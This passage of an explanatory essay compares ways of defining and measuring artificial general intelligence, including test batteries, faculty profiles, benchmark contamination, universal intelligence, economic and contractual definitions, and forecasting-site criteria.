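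Memory storage has the strictest conditions. The tester presents a story, a phone number or a procedure, gives the system about two days' worth of other experiences, and then asks about it in a new session. Neither model retained enough to earn any points. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this failure perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that can't keep learning has to be told the context again each time.

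"Well-educated adult" is a misleading name for the standard of comparison. Many well-educated adults would not reach the 90th percentile on the pattern puzzles, solve competition algebra, or earn top marks on two science exams. Some points also depend on generating realistic images and short videos, which a person can't do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test. The definition may still be useful, but a score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 had 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

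### A newer model, and a file of notes

In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues had published no official score for any 2026 model. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5 if it ran in a harness, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%.

A harness that keeps notes between sessions could let a model with frozen weights recall a story from the previous day. The rules for the memory tests forbid "external tools", such as internet search, but don't specify whether a file of notes counts as one, which could affect the model's score by up to 10 points.

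Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be reluctant to award those points. They describe long inputs and web searches as "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to cover for its weaknesses, and warn that long inputs stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. For real storage, they suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

A definition based on what a system can do shouldn't depend on how the system remembers. If notes fail after a few weeks, testers can show this by running the test for that long. A harness that still gives the right answers after a month should get credit for them, just as a person who keeps a good diary would.

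### Profiles instead of a total

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor to its levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten "faculties": perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The learning faculty includes learning a skill through practice, learning by watching others, and learning a language.

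In this procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, and an independent body should audit them and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile, with no overall score.

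Burnell and colleagues offer a better comparison with people than Hendrycks and colleagues do, because they measure a defined group on the same tasks. They say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while a system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. They don't say which profile of scores would make a system an AGI. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on every faculty, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

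Scoring above the median on every faculty is much harder than being average overall. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would do it. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the proportion would be one in 11. If a judge used this as the pass mark, most of the human sample would probably fail.

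The framework has no results yet because many of the tests don't exist, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues present are hypothetical. They find large gaps in tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to create the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

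| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Resource condition | Pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale | most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | skilled adults | none | the 50th percentile | a benchmark that does not exist yet |
| The Marcus-Brundage list | ten listed tasks | none for most tasks | minutes or hours to learn a video game | eight of the ten | a decision by judges |
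| Hendrycks and colleagues | tests of ten abilities | a well-educated adult | time limits and no outside tools on some tests | 100% | tests that anyone can run |
| Burnell and colleagues | private tests of ten faculties | a representative sample of adults | the same instructions, examples and tools as people | none stated | independently audited results |

None of the four limits the data, computing power or money that a developer may spend on training before the test.

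### A score of 90% without long-term memory

A system with full marks on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and none on long-term memory storage would score 90%, because each ability counts for 10%. It could solve hard mathematical problems and discuss a film it had just watched. But if it took the insurer's three-week course for new clerks, it would start each day with no memory of the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

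Strictly speaking, the definition excludes this system. The pass mark is 100%, so a system needs full marks on every ability and can't make up for a low score on one with high scores on others. But 100% is too strict to be practical. One point is for popular culture, including recognising well-known songs, and a system that lost only that point would not be an AGI.

A lower pass mark lets a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses. If the mark were 95%, a system could pass with zero on both induction (worth 4%) and adaptation (worth 1%). Induction is working out a rule from examples, and adaptation is noticing from feedback that the rule has changed. A system that could do neither would be very poor at learning an unfamiliar job.

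A different way of combining the scores might prevent this. The table compares three methods for three invented systems.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on nine abilities, 0 out of 10 on memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Full marks on nine abilities, 1 out of 10 on memory storage | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 8 out of 10 on every ability | 80% | 80% | 80% |

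The geometric mean is a poor guide to whether a system lacks something important, and the lowest score is a better one. A system's geometric mean could rise from 0% to 79% because it learned to recall a phone number after two days, which would barely help it in a job.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a definition based on test scores. A system's score for each family of abilities, such as memory or reasoning, is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a given level, it must meet a separate threshold in every family. The level labelled "AGI" also requires a system to keep improving itself without help, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a failure to learn.

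Measurement errors matter more when a rule judges a system by its worst result. Suppose a system is good enough on all ten abilities but has an independent 5% chance of failing each test by accident. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Testers would have to repeat the tests or set the thresholds slightly below the level they want.

Requiring every ability also misclassifies some people. A blind professor could score at most 84% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, losing 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory, and 2 for the picture version of the pattern puzzles. Someone with severe amnesia but full marks on everything else would score 90%, even though only the professor could learn a new job in the ordinary way. The average ranks the two in the wrong order, and a rule that requires every ability would classify neither as generally intelligent.

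The best compromise is probably to set a separate minimum for learning and long-term memory and to average the rest. People can often replace sight with hearing or touch, but they have no good substitute for retaining what they learn. Even then, Hendrycks and colleagues' tests would not measure learning. Their memory tasks check whether a system can recall a story or follow a short procedure days later, but not whether it gets better at handling claims after a month of practice. Burnell and colleagues include learning through practice, but learning is one of the faculties for which they find too few tests.

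### Leaked questions and faulty marking

The meaning of these scores also depends on the quality of the questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check.

OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found faulty tests that rejected correct repairs in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

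Contamination raises a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. If the faulty tests rejected every repair except the one the project adopted, an excellent programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84%. A pass mark of 90% would then exclude that programmer but admit a model that had memorised the adopted repairs. New benchmarks also need checking. OpenAI has since also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that Scale AI designed to resist contamination.

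Many of the pass marks set by Hendrycks and colleagues refer to public datasets, whose answers a system may have memorised. For example, a system can earn the full 2% for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that has been public since 2021. They accept such a score only if further checks suggest that the system hasn't memorised the answers, and they advise testers to rephrase the questions or write similar ones. Rephrasing helps to detect word-for-word recall but is less effective against a model that has learned the trick to each problem, so newly written questions are safer.

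### When nearly every answer is right

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after errors were found in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

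The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would correspond to only about 9% on the others. Most of the improvement must have come from the models, whether through better mathematics or training on similar problems.

Saturation is a serious problem for a test that ranks models, but not necessarily for one that sets a pass mark. A reading test for ten-year-olds still shows whether someone can read at that level, even though most adults can pass it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so GPT-6 Astra could not raise that score by solving harder problems. This limit is an advantage in a definition of human-level ability, because superhuman mathematics shouldn't make up for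 poor memory.

A saturated test undermines a definition when people no longer believe that passing it is enough. If someone had defined AGI in July 2025 as a score of 90% on Tier 4, Astra would have met the definition 14 months later. But its score would not have shown whether it could learn to process insurance claims, because a hard test is not necessarily a broad one.

### The same test in people and machines

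Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can have high construct validity for people but very little for machines. For example, asking someone to repeat ten words tests how much they can hold in mind, because the words are gone once spoken. A language model still has all ten words in its input when it answers, so repeating them correctly may be weak evidence that it can keep track of a complicated situation.

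The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest that this is a general problem. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning, although people who are good at one are usually good at the other. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but none for visual reasoning or long-term storage. If a child's scores were this uneven, an educational psychologist would suspect a brain injury or a marking error.

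High scores for on-the-spot reasoning, like high scores on ARC's puzzles, may not predict a model's other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give the ten abilities equal weight instead of counting reasoning for more, which is sensible when the right weights are unknown. But the list of abilities also comes from correlations between people's scores, and nobody has shown that machine abilities divide in the same way. Intelligence tests may omit an ability that nearly everyone has because people hardly differ in it, and a machine could lack that ability and still score 100%.

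Todd also guesses that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. His examples of weaknesses in early 2026 included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it. Each task combines many of the ten abilities over days or weeks, and a system could be good at every ability separately but still lose track of the work.

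Some evidence does suggest that a model with a high score on one test is likely to score high on others, at least among models of the same general type. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many of a model's capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to pretrain it. But this correlation could arise simply because companies that build bigger models also improve them in many other ways. It would not justify inferring from a model's algebra score that it can learn a job.

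Burnell and colleagues count construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their results, and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. One way would be to give 20 models the full set of tests, train each for a month in several real jobs, and see which scores predicted how well the models did the jobs. If none did, the tests might still describe the models accurately but would be a poor basis for calling any of them an AGI.

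### What fixed tests do well

Definitions by test scores are generally easier to check and quicker to apply than other kinds. An outsider can give Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks to any publicly available model, and a company that disputes the result can run them again. Most of the tests take minutes or hours, and the memory tests take days, whereas judging whether a system can learn 59 jobs, at three days each, would take months.

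Test scores can also show which abilities a system lacks. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, and its results showed no progress on long-term memory since GPT-4 but a great deal on mathematics. Developers can act on that information, and employers can use it to decide which work not to give the model, which they couldn't do if they knew only that it was "not yet AGI".

The strongest answer to contamination and saturation is to define the tasks and let testers replace the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, not a dataset, and usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. The story-recall task, for example, requires a new story of about 3,000 words with several characters and interlocking plots. A tester can write one the night before the test, so no model could have trained on it, and can discard an ambiguous story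 without changing the definition.

New questions make scores harder to compare, though. One tester's story may be more confusing than another's, and one marker may accept an answer that another rejects. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people may arrive at different totals and leave readers to judge whose marking is reasonable. These differences are tolerable when systems score 27% and 57%, but they could determine whether a system close to the pass mark passes. Testers could reduce the problem by giving each new set of questions to a sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, and lowering the pass mark if people find the new set harder. This would make each round of testing slower and more expensive, but it would keep the standard tied to human performance after the original questions leaked.

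## Definitions by open-ended capability

Some definitions of AGI name no tests, because a company can train a system specifically for the tests it knows about. One kind requires a system to do any task that people can do, another requires it to do work of great economic value, and a third requires it to keep inventing things. A system could meet one of these requirements without coming close to meeting the others. A program that kept finding new strategies for a single board game forever would be inventive but not general, while a reliable office assistant might do almost any ordinary task without ever inventing anything.

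### Any task a human can do

Goldfeder and colleagues quote a definition by Demis Hassabis in which an AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This is close to what most people mean by the term.

The word "cognitive" in Hassabis's definition excludes physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American. The definition would leave out greasing a car and having a fight. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition without physical skills such as walking is not really general. That is a fair complaint about the name, but a definition can be limited to cognitive tasks if it says so. Judges would still have to decide whether mixed tasks, such as a nurse's search for a vein, count as cognitive.

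The word "humans" is a bigger problem. If it means that the system must do every task that at least one person can do, the system has to translate Portuguese, design bridges and compose symphonies, and no human counts as generally intelligent. No single person can do all these tasks or has time to learn them, since 500 skilled jobs at two years each would take 1,000 years.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepts something like that conclusion. She told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in machines or in nature, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. For instance, young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. People who agree with her should probably stop using the term AGI, while those who keep using it need a standard that humans can meet.

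The usual reply is to compare the system with the median adult on each task. This removes most expert work from the comparison, because the median adult can't do it (translating Portuguese, for example). But a typical person would still fail if every task counted, as with Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties.

A better method would be to give the same random tasks to the system and to a sample of adults, and compare how many each completes. If the median adult completed 120 tasks out of 200, the pass mark would be 120. A system might reach 120 by doing expert tasks while failing tasks that nearly everyone can do, so judges could add a second condition, such as completing almost all the tasks that 95% of adults complete. They could also let the adults train for a month first, as in the proposal described earlier, which would raise the standard on anything people learn quickly.

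### Looking for a failure

No finite number of tests can prove that a system can do every task, because it might fail the next one. Testers can only estimate how often it fails. As with Ng's work trials, 59 successes in a row on random tasks would support the claim that the system fails at most 5% of them. But random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails one task in 1,000, 59 random tasks have less than a 6% chance of including one it fails.

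Judges might pay 100 challengers to spend six months looking for tasks that ordinary adults can do and the system can't. The challengers would concentrate on likely weaknesses, such as long jobs in which the instructions keep changing. A failure should count only if most of a group of adults succeed at the same task, because otherwise a challenger could win with an unsolved problem in mathematics.

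Even then, judges shouldn't fail a system because of one counterexample. Challengers who spent six months on a particular person would surely find something easy that this person couldn't do. A pattern among the failures matters more. Fifty unrelated slips would count less against the system than fifty failures that all involved remembering what happened the day before.

Another difficulty with random sampling is that nobody has a complete list of human tasks. Somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how often each should come up.

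### Which tasks, and in what proportion

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that generality always depends on this decision. The paper defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of drawing each one, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources. A system must meet nine conditions, which include learning within a task and benefiting from practice on earlier tasks. The first condition is breadth:

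P(performance on a task drawn from D ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the probability distribution over tasks, θ is the pass mark on each task, and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail.

Suppose δ is 5% and a system succeeds at 98% of written tasks but only 40% of phone calls. If phone calls make up 2% of D, the system succeeds at 96.8% of tasks and passes. If they make up 10%, the same system succeeds at 92.2% and fails.

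Majumdar's proof uses a more extreme case, in which one distribution contains only a task that the agent does well and the other contains only a task that it does badly. This shows that the verdict can change with D, but nobody would use either distribution to test generality. The proof also omits some of the nine conditions. One requires earlier practice to raise performance by a set margin, and choosing an easy task doesn't guarantee that.

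The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in D can overturn a verdict of AGI, but the proof doesn't support this. The proof mixes a task that the agent fails into D with weight η, and the theorem holds only when η is larger than δ. If the definition tolerates 5% failures, the theorem applies only to shifts of more than 5%. In the example above, phone calls would have to rise from 2% to more than 5.2% of all tasks. A tiny shift can change the verdict only when a system has barely passed, which is true of any test with a pass mark.

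Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI, and that an agent can't reliably certify itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program will do. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, testers can run them all, or run a sample and state the margin of error if there are too many.

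Despite these problems, a claim that a system is an AGI is still incomplete until somebody specifies the tasks and their weights, whether the definition is based on learning or on benchmarks. Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify a distribution, which is a reason to specify one. For a definition based on human ability, a sensible choice would be the tasks that people in some country do, weighted by the hours they spend on them.

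### Every computable environment

A definition could also include every possible task and weight them by a mathematical rule. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this by measuring how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

π is the agent. Each μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a program could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

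K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity that Chollet calls H. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that looks for simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

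In one of these environments, the agent is at the bottom of a playground slide. Each round, it can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a larger reward. Resting for the first two rounds earns 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting. Deep Blue would have a very low Υ because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

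Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find K in general. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure the descriptions, and a different language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a practical test. They suggest that testers could estimate it by using randomly generated programs as environments. Testers could also work through the programs from shortest to longest, resetting the agent each time so that it can't learn the order.

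Goldfeder and colleagues object that no agent with finite resources could do well in such a vast range of environments, and that the measure emphasises ability over adaptation. Neither objection is quite right. Environments beyond some length have very little weight in total, so an agent could get close to the maximum without mastering them. The agent also isn't told which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn the rules and may lose rewards while learning.

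The main difficulty with using Υ to define AGI is that it has no pass mark and no human comparator. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that people would not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing the senses. A measure on which people might do badly can't show whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

### Economically valuable work

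OpenAI's charter narrows the range of tasks to work with economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes trivial and useless tasks, and pay gives some indication of how much a task matters.

But "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose a system outperforms people in occupations that employ 60% of workers but pay only 40% of wages. It counts as AGI if "most" is measured by workers, but not by wages. The answer can also change after the system goes on sale. If machines do bookkeeping for almost nothing, the market value of bookkeeping falls, and the work that only people can do becomes a larger share of the total value. A system could therefore pass at one year's prices and fail at the next year's without getting any worse. Fixing the occupations and wages at a particular date would avoid this.

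Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more concrete test in 2023. A system would receive $100,000 and have a few months to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research and design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, although a human could open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman meant the test for what he called artificial capable intelligence, a stage before AGI.

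The test has a clear pass mark and limits money and time, which few definitions do. But most people would fail it, and a system could pass by luck. If 1,000 copies each took a gamble with a 1% chance of a tenfold return, about ten would probably pass. The result also depends on competitors, because the first system to find an unserved market might make its million, while an equally able system a year later might find the market full.

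Law and custom also affect economic tests. A medical system might diagnose patients better than doctors do but earn nothing because only a doctor may sign the prescription. It could still count as outperforming doctors under the charter's wording, which can be read as comparing the work itself, but it would fail a test based on revenue or the number of jobs replaced. Some surveys instead cover occupations that machines could fully take over, whether or not employers use the machines.

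### When AGI was a clause in a contract

A contract that depends on AGI needs a definite date on which AGI arrives. For years, OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, whose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if AGI arrived. Yet Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner.

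In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of intelligence. Apple makes roughly that much profit in a year by selling phones and services. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's might earn nothing while being just as capable.

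Under terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement what criteria the panel would use. A panel can settle a contractual dispute without criteria, since the companies only need a final decision, but two panels with the same evidence could decide differently.

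In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause with calendar dates, which anyone can check. Under the new terms from OpenAI (2026), the revenue payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, the revenue share no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

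### Invention without a fixed end

Some researchers care more about whether a system can keep producing new things than about how many existing tasks it can do. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products could be aircraft designs, proofs or ways of playing a game.

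Let ℓ(t, T) be the error an observer can expect when predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The definition has two conditions:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later product T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The novelty condition means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. The learnability condition means that an observer who keeps studying the system's products gets better at predicting later ones. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next.

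Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien that already knows everything about flight finds nothing new in them. An aerospace engineering student finds the designs novel and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was open-ended to human observers during its training. Each version found strong moves that experts didn't expect, and players who studied them improved. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so open-endedness isn't enough for AGI. It isn't necessary for human-level ability either, since a good insurance clerk may do work that an experienced manager can predict almost perfectly.

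Hughes and colleagues propose open-endedness as a requirement for superhuman intelligence, not for AGI. They argued in 2024 that the foundation models of the time, such as those behind chatbots, were not open-ended. Such a model learns from fixed data, so an observer who could model the same data would eventually stop being surprised by its output. They acknowledged that retraining and new material in the input weaken this argument. It is weaker still for a system that runs experiments and stores the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places systems with added memory, and agents that modify themselves, somewhere between static models and fully open-ended ones.

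Nobody can observe a system for ever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. For example, they estimate that AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of variations of simulated games, remained open-ended for about a month before its novelty levelled off. Another weakness of the formula is that it allows the increases in novelty to become arbitrarily small. Errors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on rise for ever without reaching 1. A practical test would need a minimum increase and a limit on the computing power the system may use to achieve it.

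### From what Einstein knew to general relativity

Hassabis has suggested a test of invention with a specific target. Developers would train a model only on material from before a date such as 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff restricts the model's resources by excluding any knowledge that Einstein couldn't have had. It doesn't limit computing power, the number of attempts, or the amount of older text, so the model could train on far more of that text than Einstein read.

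Nobody can run this test on existing commercial models, because all of them were trained on text about general relativity. A developer would have to train a new model and keep later editions, modern introductions and misdated documents out of its training data. Much less text survives from before 1911 than from the internet age, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little data to become competent at anything.

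The judges could also give away much of the answer by asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time. If the model produced a million theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done an important part of the work. The model should have to choose its own best theory and defend it with evidence available at the time. Einstein, for example, checked his theory against a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

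Success under these conditions would be strong evidence of creativity. Failure would be only weak evidence against AGI, because thousands of physicists had roughly the same knowledge as Einstein and almost none of them came close. As with FrontierMath, one success would also be a narrow basis for claiming generality.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparator | Resource condition | Pass mark | Evidence |
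|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's definition | pretty much any cognitive task | "humans" | none | being able to do them | none stated |
| Legg and Hutter's Υ | all computable environments | none | none | none | estimates from a sample of environments |
| Suleyman's test | running an online retail business | none | $100,000 and a few months | $1 million | the accounts |
| The 2023 Microsoft agreement | anything profitable | none | none | the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | not public |
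| Hughes and colleagues' open-endedness | producing new things | none | none | products that stay novel and learnable | an observer's predictions |
| The Einstein test | discovering general relativity | Einstein | no knowledge from after about 1911 | the theory | the theory and the model's defence of it |

### The argument that AI already qualifies

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that machines have already reached human-level intelligence. They hold that no single person can do everything the strict definitions demand, so it is unfair to demand it of a machine. The lead author is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Joseph Chen who objected to measuring intelligence by learning efficiency.

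Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist.

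This is a good argument against denying that a model is an AGI because it hasn't matched Einstein, since the same reasoning would disqualify nearly everyone. However, *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The first phrase can describe a quality that a system has to some degree, while people often use the second for a machine with about the same breadth of ability as a person. Evidence that a model has a good deal of general intelligence doesn't show that it has this breadth.

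Chen and colleagues are right to compare a machine with an individual person rather than with all of humanity. But a person's breadth consists largely of what they could learn, and an olympiad medal doesn't measure how much a model could learn.

Chen and colleagues could reply that we call people intelligent without first testing how well they learn a new job. We can do that because we have seen so many people learn new jobs that we can reasonably expect the next person to do so too. For a language model with frozen weights, evidence that it can learn has to come from tests of learning.

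## How forecasting questions define AGI

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his yearly State of AI Report, and the last one was "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions at the end of each year, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the AGI prediction has no definition, so it is unclear how Benaich could grade it.

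Forecasting websites and surveys provide some of the most detailed operational definitions of AGI in use. The websites publish resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine which answer to a question was right. Surveys usually give people a definition before asking when they expect AGI.

### Four tests for one system

The best-known example is *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question opened in January 2020 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. To count as AGI, a single system has to meet four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

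| Criterion | Pass mark | Limit on learning | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | none | disputed |
| Winograd schemas | 90% | none | met |
| SAT mathematics | the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages | fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | score met, limit impossible for outsiders to check |
| Montezuma's Revenge | explore all 24 rooms | less than 100 hours of play | open |

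The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Nobody ever won its silver prize, which was for a program that could pass in text alone. The contest appears to have ended after 2019, so settling this criterion would require a similar test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges chatted with a person and a model for five minutes, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona.

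That result probably doesn't meet the criterion. The judges were students and online workers, but the site's administrators interpret the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. Such a judge could expose most commercial models by asking for help with something dangerous, because they refuse in a recognisable way. A developer could change this but has little reason to build a product that passes for a person.

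Winograd schemas test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that language models had exceeded 90% accuracy. Many of the sentences are public, so part of the score may come from models having seen them in training, but the criterion doesn't exclude such scores.

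In 2016, the 75th percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, was 600 out of 800. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700. By definition, about three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile, so it is doubtful that a typical graduate could "easily" reach it.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because they can play for a long time without scoring a point. The two-hour Atari tests described earlier exclude this game. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported a program that occasionally completed the first level. But they trained their programs for about 2 billion frames or more, which is over 9,000 hours of play, while the criterion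 allows fewer than 100 hours.

A current language model might do much better, since it can reason about keys and doors and has probably read descriptions of the game. The criterion limits practice but not pretraining, so a model that had memorised a map of all 24 rooms could pass. The limit would then measure something quite different from what it did in 2020, when programs normally started the game knowing nothing.

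All four criteria also have to be met by a single "unified" system that could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe objects while playing. This rules out a chatbot connected to a separate game-playing program, as well as four different models that each meet one criterion.

In February 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* still described this question as a forecast of the "first AGI". By March 2023, Metaculus had changed the title to "weakly general AI" but kept all four criteria. According to the question's original text, these criteria set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a test of full parity with people. An old forecast of "AGI" and a new forecast of "weak AGI" may therefore refer to the same four tests.

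### Fewer than ten exams

The limit on SAT exams is an unusual attempt to write a resource condition into a forecasting question. A system could train on other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. The limit's apparent purpose was to test whether a system could apply general mathematical knowledge to an exam it had barely seen.

A copy of Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows that the clause was still in the text in March 2023. At least one later quotation of the criteria omits it, so Metaculus has probably removed it since. It is unclear when or why, though the obvious reason would be that nobody could enforce it.

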